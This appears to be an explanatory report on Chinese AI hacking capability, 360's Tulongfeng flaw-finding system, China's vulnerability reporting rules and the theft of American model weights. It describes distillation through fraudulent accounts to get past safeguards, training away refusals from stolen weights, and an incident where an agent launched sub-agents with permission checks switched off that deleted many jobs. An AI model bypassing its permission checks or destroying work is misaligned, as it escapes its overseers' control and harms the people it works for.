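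Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which covers recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the program's protections switched on. A version trained on all the data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the release version solved 81 per cent.

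The reduction is small next to the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which scored 33 per cent on the same test, according to The Next Web. However, the 81 per cent isn't comparable to the American models' 76 per cent on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but never on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks must be much easier for it.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes Moonshot as saying that it does not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This would fit the other estimates of the lag, but it rests on Moonshot's own test.

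Removing the data restricts what other people can download but doesn't reduce Moonshot's own abilities. Moonshot trained the stronger version for the comparison, and the Chinese government could presumably get it. Russia and Iran would have to use the restricted version or train the missing skill back in. Li and colleagues raised the hacking scores of other open-weight models by training them further on security examples, so restoring the skill is realistic for a group with enough chips.

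Alibaba made a similar announcement about Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Singh (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*, reports that the company kept training material about finding and repairing flaws and removed material about attacks. Finding a flaw is also the first step of an attack, so the material Alibaba kept is useful to attackers too. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) adds that Alibaba's own experts reviewed the model and concluded that it had become much better at defence and safer against offensive use. The coverage gives no hacking score, so Qwen4-Max cannot be compared with Kimi or GLM.

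Qwen4-Max is also a closed model, although Alibaba plans to release smaller open-weight versions. Arena.ai, which ranks models, provisionally placed Qwen4-Max first among Chinese models and fifth overall. Tests of open-weight models alone therefore no longer cover the best that Chinese companies can build.

Leading Chinese developers still rarely publish safety test results. The research company SemiAnalysis found that they had done so for 3.6 per cent of 857 models, or about 31, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. Tencent has since said that it limited the security training of its Hy4 model to defence.

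### Where the scores mislead

The tests can make Chinese models look better than they are. The Last Ones was built with a route through it from start to finish, which a real network may not have. Most of the benchmarks are public, so developers can train on them or on very similar tasks. Zhipu said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. If the same is true of hacking, the real lag is longer than the public tests suggest.

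The tests can also understate the Chinese models' abilities. AISI made no special effort to draw out their best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their maximum ability. A state's hackers would adapt a model to their own tools and train it further on the kinds of targets they care about.

Both institutes also compared the Chinese models with American ones whose outer safeguards were off. That is the right way to compare what each country can build, but a hacker with an ordinary account never gets the unrestricted American model. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. A hacker who wants an exploit may therefore get more use from a weaker model that always tries than from a stronger one that usually refuses.

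### Price and computing power

Open models are also cheap, which partly makes up for their lower reliability. AISI estimates that a full attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could run about 70 cyber range attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts don't help if the model always stalls at the same step.

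Computing power is the strongest reason to expect the gap to last. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

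The comparison covers only one site in each country, not total capacity. Chinese developers have other data centres, and some may have restricted Nvidia chips, as the US government alleges of Moonshot. But the shortage affects the stage of training that made Kimi K3.1 Pro better at hacking, since Moonshot credits the gains to extra computing power. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks both the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

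Chinese companies have responded by making models that need less computation to run. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion weights but uses only 71 billion of them for each token, about 3 per cent, and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. The chips still have to hold all the weights, but they do much less arithmetic. This helps a spy service run a finished model against selected targets, but it helps less with a large search for zero-days, where the country with more chips can run more copies at once. Anthropic needed a thousand runs to find the old OpenBSD flaw.

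Chinese computing power was already limited when the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and GLM-5.3 came out under the same limits. Some of that progress may have come from training on American models' answers, which is how Zhipu tried to copy an American model's hacking skills while preparing GLM-5.3. If such training was important, the lag depends partly on how well American companies protect their newest models.

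Unreleased models make the true gap harder to judge. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Axios in June that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting AI tools that find flaws. If the final rules discourage companies from publishing their best hacking models, outside testers will see less of what China can do.

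The evidence so far suggests a lag of about four months for exploit writing and probably a longer one for long operations. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If AISI's range of 4 to 7 months still holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would appear between January and April 2027, unless Chinese developers decide not to release it.

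## The Chinese firm 360 and its system for finding software flaws

On 24 June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360 Security Technology, told a conference in Beijing that China could not wait for its models to catch up with American ones. He presented Tulongfeng, which searches software for flaws and which he called "China's version of Mythos", and Yitianzhen, which automates defence against attacks and the response to break-ins. 360 became known for its antivirus software and now also sells security to companies and government bodies. Zhou sits on China's top political advisory body.

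In The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Zhou conceded that Chinese models are 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability. 360 tries to make up the difference by combining the model with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. Zhou compared the American approach to raising a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team. He said the team had "Mythos-equivalent capabilities".

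360 has a defensive reason to build such a system. Project Glasswing gave Western companies an early look at flaws in their software, and analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese companies would have to find and patch flaws by themselves (ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*). But Zhou described AI that finds flaws as a national strategic asset that could give China an advantage in cyberattacks.

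### What outsiders can confirm

Zhou said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3 per cent. Reuters could not verify either number. The rest may include real flaws awaiting review, as well as duplicates, harmless bugs and false alarms.

The main independent assessment came out two months before the launch. Eugenio Benincasa, a senior researcher at ETH Zurich, studied 360's Chinese-language announcements for Natto Thoughts, a research group that follows China's security industry. The announcements described an earlier system of cooperating AI agents, probably the forerunner of Tulongfeng. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, 360 said this system had found close to 1,000 flaws, more than 50 of them serious, in products such as Windows, Microsoft Office and Android.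 360 also said the system had contributed to about half of the flaws the company found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest that 360 won. The contest published no results, as VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* notes, so outsiders cannot check the AI's share.

Two of the flaws can be looked up. 360 says its agent took minutes to find a critical Office flaw, CVE-2026-32190, that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. TechBullion, in an article that gives 360's side, says Microsoft acknowledged the discovery. An acknowledgement would confirm that the flaw was real and that 360 reported it, but not how much of the work the AI did. 360 also claimed a Windows kernel flaw, CVE-2026-24293, but Microsoft credits it to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. 360 may have found it independently and reported it later, or the claim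 may be false.

Benincasa concluded that 360's abilities looked significant but did not match the reasoning described for Mythos. He thought they were closer to those of Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of flaw research but does not run the whole process by itself. Even if 360 had exaggerated, he told Bloomberg, AI was becoming "a scalable engine for vulnerability research" and 360 was well placed to advance that in China (Insurance Journal (2026)).

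Anthropic's claims were also hard to check in April, when the company was publicly credited with finding only a few dozen flaws. But Mozilla said Mythos had helped it find more than 270 flaws in Firefox, and AISI tested the model. No outside tester has published results for Tulongfeng. 360 has not disclosed which models Tulongfeng runs on, according to The Geek's *Китайская ИИ-модель GLM-5.2 догнала Mythos в тестах кибербезопасности*.

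Zhou's claim that only 360 had made this approach work is doubtful. The internet company Tencent described its own multi-agent system, which had found 33 zero-days, in *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (9 April 2026). Tencent pointed out that automated scanning now covers programs that nobody used to audit because they were too obscure or too scattered to justify a person's time.

### What the software around the model does

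A system like Tulongfeng has the three parts that *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes: a model, its agent software and a playbook. The playbook is knowledge of how to look for flaws, such as which parts of a program to read first and which mistakes programmers often make there. Security companies have spent decades collecting this knowledge, and 360 has a lot of it.

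*Anche la Cina sviluppa l'AI per la cyber*, an article in the Italian trade publication Cyber Security 360, which is unconnected with the Chinese firm, describes Tulongfeng as several modules that work in sequence. Some read the code, trace how data moves through it and generate tests that might make it fail. Others then discard false alarms, write a proof of concept and suggest a fix. According to Red Hot Cyber, Tulongfeng also analyses its finished work and uses the results in later searches.

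Most of the value may lie in discarding false alarms. Suppose a model marks 10,000 suspicious places in a large program and 100 of them are real flaws. A second model checks the list, keeps 90 per cent of the real flaws and rejects 95 per cent of the false ones. That leaves 90 real flaws and 495 false alarms, so about 85 per cent of the reports are wrong. A proof of concept is a much stricter check, because if the system can make the program crash with a particular input, the bug exists. It works less well for flaws that cause no crash, such as a website showing one customer another customer's records.

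The software also lets a company combine models. Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, treats models as interchangeable in its own scanning system and may use one to find possible flaws and another to check them. A single model tends to look at code the same way each time and so miss the same flaws.

Zhou's contrast between a genius and a team is exaggerated, because Mythos Preview also worked inside agent software. But that software was simple, and a weaker model needs its software to supply more of the method. If 360 built Tulongfeng with replaceable models, it could switch to a better one without rebuilding the system. Two months after Zhou's speech, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which is much better at writing exploits than earlier Chinese models.

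### Many attempts, and the step that always fails

Cheap, repeated attempts suit the search for flaws. If a model spots a particular flaw with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it spots the flaw at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model detects a flaw in 5 per cent of its runs and the runs are independent, it has a 99 per cent chance of detecting the flaw at least once in 100 runs. The real chance is lower because runs are not fully independent, and a model tends to miss the same flaws each time. Even so, the American security company Hacktron AI found that, for most applications, small models run repeatedly can find flaws more cheaply than large frontier models. In another of its tests, on 15 real flaws in a web application, frontier models still did best, but open-weight models were catching up fast.

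Writing an exploit requires getting a series of steps right. If an exploit takes ten steps and a strong model completes each one 95 per cent of the time, it finishes 60 per cent of its attempts. A weaker model that completes each step 70 per cent of the time finishes about 3 per cent. The weaker model could still succeed by trying a hundred times on its own copy of the software. But if it can never complete one particular step, more attempts don't help, which would explain why Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 finished no exploits on ExploitBench.

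Hacktron AI tested for the same weakness by giving several models a working exploit called php2shell and asking them to adapt it to a new target. Two frontier models gained control of the target. Three open-weight models did not, even though they did not have to find a flaw or invent an exploit. The test covered only one exploit, however, and a hacker could have helped the weaker models with the difficult part.

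In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese systems had matched Mythos in "some cybersecurity scenarios", according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*, whose headline omits the "some". The finding rested largely on tests by Semgrep, which sells software for finding flaws in code. Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on certain tasks. With additional prompting, both models could match Mythos at finding bugs, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, more cautiously puts GLM-5.2 "roughly in the same range" on targeted flaw-finding tests.

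The result for Opus 4.8 matters as much as the one for GLM-5.2. Anthropic sold Opus 4.8 to the general public, so if it could also match Mythos with better instructions, finding bugs of this kind no longer required a restricted model from either country. The Journal also reported that GLM-5.2 trailed American models on other tasks, and joint British and American tests in July showed it was far behind at writing exploits. These findings are compatible with Semgrep's result, because Semgrep measured the part of the work in which good instructions help a weaker model most.

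Good tools can make a weaker model quite effective against real networks. The security company Tenzai used Zhipu's open-weight models to win a three-month contest over the summer, according to Metz in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*. Entrants searched for flaws in live networks belonging to government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines. A contest with so many targets probably rewards finding many ordinary flaws with little effort more than breaking into one well-defended system.

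### Where the flaws go

An American company that finds a flaw in someone else's software usually tells the maker, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, allows 90 days. A Chinese rule introduced in 2021, described in Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, forbids researchers to publicise a zero-day or pass it to a foreign broker, and requires a company that learns of a flaw to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced these reports to a national database that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, can see.

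The reports are valuable because the ministry can receive them long before a flaw is fixed. If the ministry hears of a flaw on day two and the maker takes 90 days to publish a fix, state hackers could have almost three months to exploit it.

Within months of the rule, an Alibaba researcher found one of the worst flaws in a decade, in free software maintained by the American Apache foundation. The researcher reported it to Apache, as international custom requires, and the ministry punished Alibaba by suspending a partnership with it. Other Chinese companies could see that they might be punished too if they told a foreign maker first.

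The Ministry of State Security also runs its own vulnerability database. The Atlantic Council counted 151 private security companies that report flaws to it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) says many Chinese companies do so voluntarily in return for financial benefits. According to TechBullion, flaws that 360 reports carry identifiers from China's national databases, including this one. If so, by 360's own account, at least some of the flaws it finds reach the spy agency.

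In an older study, the security company Recorded Future examined 300 flaws, chosen for unusual delays or for links to Chinese state hacking, and concluded that the ministry probably assessed the most serious ones for use in operations before publishing them. One was a Microsoft Office flaw that appeared in the ministry's database 57 days after it appeared in the American one, and a Chinese group was exploiting it during the delay. That flaw was already public in the United States, so the delay mostly kept Chinese readers uninformed. The 2021 rule, by contrast, gives the ministry access to flaws that are not public anywhere.

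### Contests and contractors

Hacking contests are another source of flaws. Zhou argued in 2017 that Chinese researchers should stop taking their discoveries abroad, and the Tianfu Cup began as a domestic alternative to Pwn2Own, an international contest that pays hackers to break into popular products. A 2018 rule required entrants to give their findings to the government. After two years without a contest, the Tianfu Cup returned in January 2026 under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police (Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*). Its targets included the iPhone 17 and Windows 11. The prize money was about $140,000, down from $1.9 million in 2021, so 360 and the other entrants probably did not take part for the money.

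Most Chinese hacking contests use purpose-built exercises, so they train people rather than find flaws in real software. A second Atlantic Council study counted 129 different contests since 2004, and 45 to 56 a year recently, with support from the police, the spy agency and the military. China also wanted to automate the search for flaws long before Mythos. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed contests in which programs found, patched and exploited flaws without human players.

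Private companies connect these people to operations. Experts told The Wire China for *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) that some Chinese security companies go beyond defending clients and take part in offensive hacking. FDD reports that many also have "cyber militia" units, whose members serve under the Chinese military. In August 2025 Microsoft cut back its early warnings to Chinese security companies about software flaws.

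### How a modest model could still pay off

Benincasa thinks these connections may matter more than any technical comparison with Mythos, because better discovery in a Chinese company can turn more directly into attacks. The argument is strongest for exploit writing, where the model is weakest. A system like Tulongfeng can find many real flaws but fail to write exploits for most of them, and the Chinese state has plenty of people who can write them. They would start with a confirmed flaw and a proof of concept instead of spending months searching. A spy agency also needs only a few good flaws. If 1% of Tulongfeng's 105 confirmed flaws were useful and in widely used products, that would be about one zero-day, and if 10% were, it would be about ten.

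No public evidence connects a flaw that 360's AI found to a Chinese intrusion. Such evidence would be hard to find, because 360 mostly advertises flaws it has already reported to the software's makers and would not publicize one reserved for spying. The journalist Nicole Perlroth told Che that China-linked hackers' use of zero-days "exploded" after the 2021 rule. That fits the theory, but China's hacking programmes were already growing when the rule took effect.

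AI may also make a stock of secret flaws less valuable. If 360 did find the Windows flaw that Microsoft credits to researchers in Taiwan and South Korea, several teams found it at about the same time, and the others' report ended its usefulness to a spy. This should happen more often as more people search the same software with similar models. A state would then gain more from exploiting new flaws quickly than from storing them, and 48-hour reporting also helps it do that.

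China's own networks would suffer too, because Chinese offices also run Windows. A serious flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, became public in October 2026. Within a week, American organisations had fixed more than a quarter of their exposed services, while Chinese organisations had fixed 4 per cent of theirs.

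## Theft of model weights from American laboratories

360 builds elaborate software around its models because they are weaker than the American ones. A state that stole the weights of Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber would have a stronger model and would not need an account that the developer could monitor or close. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. But Anthropic does not claim that it could stop a sophisticated state attack on its weights, and outside assessments put OpenAI in about the same position.

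### RAND's scale

AI companies now discuss this risk in terms that come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They concentrated on weights because they are the result of nearly everything expensive about building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which are now old models.

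Weights are also easier to guard than knowledge, because the file is huge and most people who work with a model never need to read the file. Many engineers do need to know the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, and any of them could pass it on from memory. RAND has since extended the framework to research ideas, which are much harder to contain.

The researchers listed 38 ways someone might steal the weights, in nine categories. Four cover digital break-ins through software flaws, stolen credentials, weak access controls or forgotten, less protected copies. The other five are attacks specific to AI models, eavesdropping on equipment and networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Strong defenses in one category do not make up for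 weak ones in another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a supplier.

Experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. They rated eight methods infeasible for amateurs, professional criminals and crime syndicates but feasible for state services, so a company that prepares only for criminals may be unprotected against all eight.

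RAND defined one security level for each class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protection it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access logs, ordinary commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; tests by outsiders | Not specified |
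| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, who work through software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can run more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; no reliance on general-purpose equipment at critical points | 4 |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone with access | 8 |

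The number of security layers makes a large difference if they are independent. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through any one layer, one attempt in 4 will get through two layers, one in 16 through four, and one in 256 through eight. But a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server would let the attacker skip all eight.

At SL3 a company still runs a fairly normal business with careful controls. At SL5 it keeps every copy of the weights that isn't serving customers on a completely isolated network, and even authorised staff cannot take large amounts of data out of the room. If something on that network breaks, the company accepts the delay instead of connecting an outside device to fix it. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

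The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. So SL5 is the researchers' best guess at what would work against such an operation, and nobody has tested it.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with security assessments of the companies. In a story carried by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

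Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to keep out China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as Mehta reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

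OpenAI answered that protecting its models is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of defence, including AI tools, according to the Greek news site Proto Thema. Anthropic said that keeping states away from the most powerful models is a national security problem that companies and government have to solve together. Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) that Anthropic also disputed the assessments, objecting that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems.

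The objection is reasonable. An outsider can learn which protections a company has but not how well they work, so the difference between "at SL3" and "just below" may mean little. But the objection does not help Anthropic on the larger point, which the company had already conceded in August.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July, has an appendix on weight security. The security blog rud.is summarises it in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use chains of new zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop them. If so, Google and the other American companies are no better protected against states.

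Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and a new login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Six of the ten have caveats, but the company blacked them out and did not identify the six. Withholding the caveats is sensible because they would point an attacker to the gaps, but the public cannot judge how much protection the controls provide.

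Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding data centres from suppliers whose security varies, and it thinks AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defenders can adapt. It also thinks its work against distillation and account fraud makes stealing the weights more attractive, by making it harder to get a model's abilities through an account.

Progress up the scale has been slow. Lisa Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on protecting AI companies from states. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Nineteen months later, the *Financial Times* report put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3. Both estimates are informal, so the true pace is uncertain.

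RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls to protect against 31 of the likelier methods of attack. RAND thinks a company could put them in place within six to twelve months, so one that started when the list came out on 25 August would finish between February and August 2027. Even then, its security would be designed to stop criminals and insiders, while OpenAI already rates Astra "Critical" for hacking.

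### The record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. Judging by letters that Representative Ro Khanna sent on 30 September 2026, few cases have come to light since. The Israeli news site ynet notes in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) that the *Financial Times* report offers no evidence that Chinese hackers had succeeded.

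RAND counted one certain leak of model weights and one arguable one by early 2024. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Both leaks became public because someone posted the file for anyone to download, whereas a spy service that had copied a model would keep quiet about it.

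The closest recent case at Anthropic involved unauthorized access to a model but not to its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key that worked on Mythos Preview. They had access to the model for about two weeks before Anthropic learned of it. Anthropic then ended the access within 90 minutes and found that the contractors had not obtained any weights or customer data.

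A theft of weights could be harder to notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Anthropic's risk report describes another incident, in which an employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of very sensitive computers. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, and without a monitoring record it still cannot confirm what the agent was trying to do. The company probably watches its weights more closely than it watched that employee's agents, but its monitoring of very sensitive computers evidently had gaps.

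RAND's interviews give a stronger reason for doubt, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Most hacking groups at that level also go undetected for years. A theft in 2025 could therefore still be secret in 2026, either because the company doesn't know about it or because the people who know haven't disclosed it.

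How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how often thefts come to light. Let $p$ be the probability one would give to a past theft before taking the silence into account, and $d$ the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. After allowing for the silence, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$, the initial probability that a theft has occurred, is 20 per cent. If nine in ten thefts become public, the absence of any public report lowers that probability to about 2 per cent. If only three in ten do, the probability falls to about 15 per cent. The 20 per cent is only an example, but RAND's experts give good reason to think that $d$, the chance that a theft becomes public, is low when the thief is a capable state.

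Chinese companies are unlikely to have had a current American model to work with. Their behaviour is better evidence of this than the lack of reported thefts. Alibaba, Moonshot and others spent months collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts, and Zhipu gave up on copying Fable because of its safeguards. A company that had Fable's weights would not have needed to do any of this. Chinese open-weight models also still trail American ones by months.

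This is weaker evidence about China's intelligence services. A service that had stolen a model might keep it from Chinese companies, because a sudden jump in a commercial product could reveal the theft. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign took a considerable risk by using ordinary Claude accounts, so at least that group probably had no stolen copy at the time.

### What a thief could do with the file

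A thief needs enough chips to run the stolen model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the size of their models, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, can stand in for one of them. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the weights alone would fill 35 of them. Five standard servers with eight chips each would hold the model and leave 400 gigabytes for the text it is working on.

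Any of the three states, even Iran, could probably get five servers, which would be enough for a team of hackers working on chosen targets. A wide search for zero-days would take more servers, and China has far more chips for that than Russia or Iran.

The thief would also need software to run the model. RAND's researchers thought a thief might work out a model's architecture from the structure of the weights. Engineers who already run large open-weight models would then have to adapt their programs to that architecture, which could take some time. They probably wouldn't need the developer's agent software, since Mythos Preview wrote its browser exploits with standard software.

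Someone who stole a model's weights would face no filters and could train away its refusals. Filters are the main difference between Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, and its restricted one, Mythos 5. The two have identical weights, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

Restricting access to Mythos does more to prevent misuse than to prevent theft, because Anthropic has to keep the same weights on enough servers to supply all of Fable's customers, and it has to protect every one of those servers. A model whose weights served only a few partners could run on far fewer machines.

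China could gain more from a stolen model than Russia or Iran because its companies could train their own models on its output. Developers who distill Claude through accounts usually see only summaries of its reasoning and get no answers to many questions about exploits. With the weights, they could generate as much full reasoning and as many answers about exploits as their chips allowed. Russia and Iran lack the means to train a frontier model, so they would mostly run the stolen one.

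The advantage would not last long. A state that stole Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, 7 April 2026, would have had a four-month head start in writing browser exploits, because in August Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at writing them and which anyone could download. The head start would have been longer for longer operations, where Chinese models lag further behind. A state could also stay ahead for longer by stealing an unreleased model, and both American companies reportedly hold some that are much stronger than their public ones.

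Hackers could still do damage in four months. Any zero-day they found would stay useful until someone else found it and the maker fixed it, and the state would keep any secrets they stole from a ministry. But because each model has a short life, a state would gain most from lasting access to a developer's network, which would let it copy every new version. Developers therefore have to find and remove intruders who are already inside, as well as stop new ones.

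### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the file gives defenders an advantage, because they can make it slow to copy. If a model has $N$ weights of $b$ bytes each and the connection out of the building carries $r$ bits per second, copying takes

$$t = \frac{8Nb}{r}$$

seconds, since each byte has eight bits. The model of 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each comes to 22.4 trillion bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2.8 terabytes |
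|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 37 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 6 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 62 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 259 days |

At 100 megabits per second, the speed of a decent home connection, copying a model's weights could take from six on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning, so security staff might have only a weekend to notice the theft.

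At 1 megabit per second, copying the weights would take 259 days, or about eight and a half months. Open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, so by then the thief could probably have downloaded an equally good model for free. Even if theft remains possible, the limit is useful when it slows copying enough that the model loses its value first. It also gives defenders the whole transfer period to spot the traffic.

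Such a limit would interfere little with answering questions in text. A token is about four bytes, so a group of servers that writes 30,000 tokens a second sends out just under 1 megabit per second. That is enough to serve 600 people at once at 50 tokens a second each.

A company with millions of users would need many such groups, however. A hundred groups limited to 1 megabit per second each could together send out 100 megabits per second, so the company has to limit and watch the total as well. It also has to plan for a smaller file, because engineers often store weights at half a byte each with a modest loss of quality. That would halve every time in the table.

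The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about limits on outbound data. Some called them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have had different work in mind, since text takes up little data but researchers who move training data or train one model across several sites send enormous amounts. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so RAND's higher security levels combine them with searches and supervision.

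RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit from SL4 upwards. An attacker who controls a company's computers could switch off a limit set in software, but could not make a slow physical connection faster.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March as a first draft for the SL5 Task Force, is built around a limit of this kind. About 100 engineers and security specialists, some from frontier AI companies, worked on the technical side. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Its threat model is an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of anything public, who have a budget of up to $1 billion and can spend years on the attack.

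The company develops its models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in sealed sections of that network called weight enclaves, each inside a single building. Only code the company has tested and signed can run there. A physical limit on each enclave's connections is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails, and staff move anything too large for the connection on encrypted storage devices. Researchers work mostly outside the enclaves.

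The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that let people through one at a time. Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks at each higher level, and critical operations require two people.

Securing the chips is harder. In a design called confidential computing, weights arrive at an AI chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them internally and encrypts anything it sends out. A hacker in control of the rest of the server would see only scrambled data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the right next step. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still fall short because part of their protection depends on the server's main processor and because commercial chipmakers don't try to defend against physical tampering.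 Changing a chip's design takes years, so AI companies have to press for these features long before they need them.

For this reason, the first draft mainly covers things that companies cannot do quickly, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't expect them to adopt it now. Even if the chips and buildings arrive on schedule, the strongest hacking models would have weaker protection for at least another year or two.

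The standard also fits some models better than others. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company whose AI does much of its research, and which therefore earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber have outside customers, so their weights must be on machines connected to the internet, at least indirectly. RAND thought in 2024 that supporting such models at SL5 would require further research. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company at SL5 could still serve customers at all.

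### The cost in research speed

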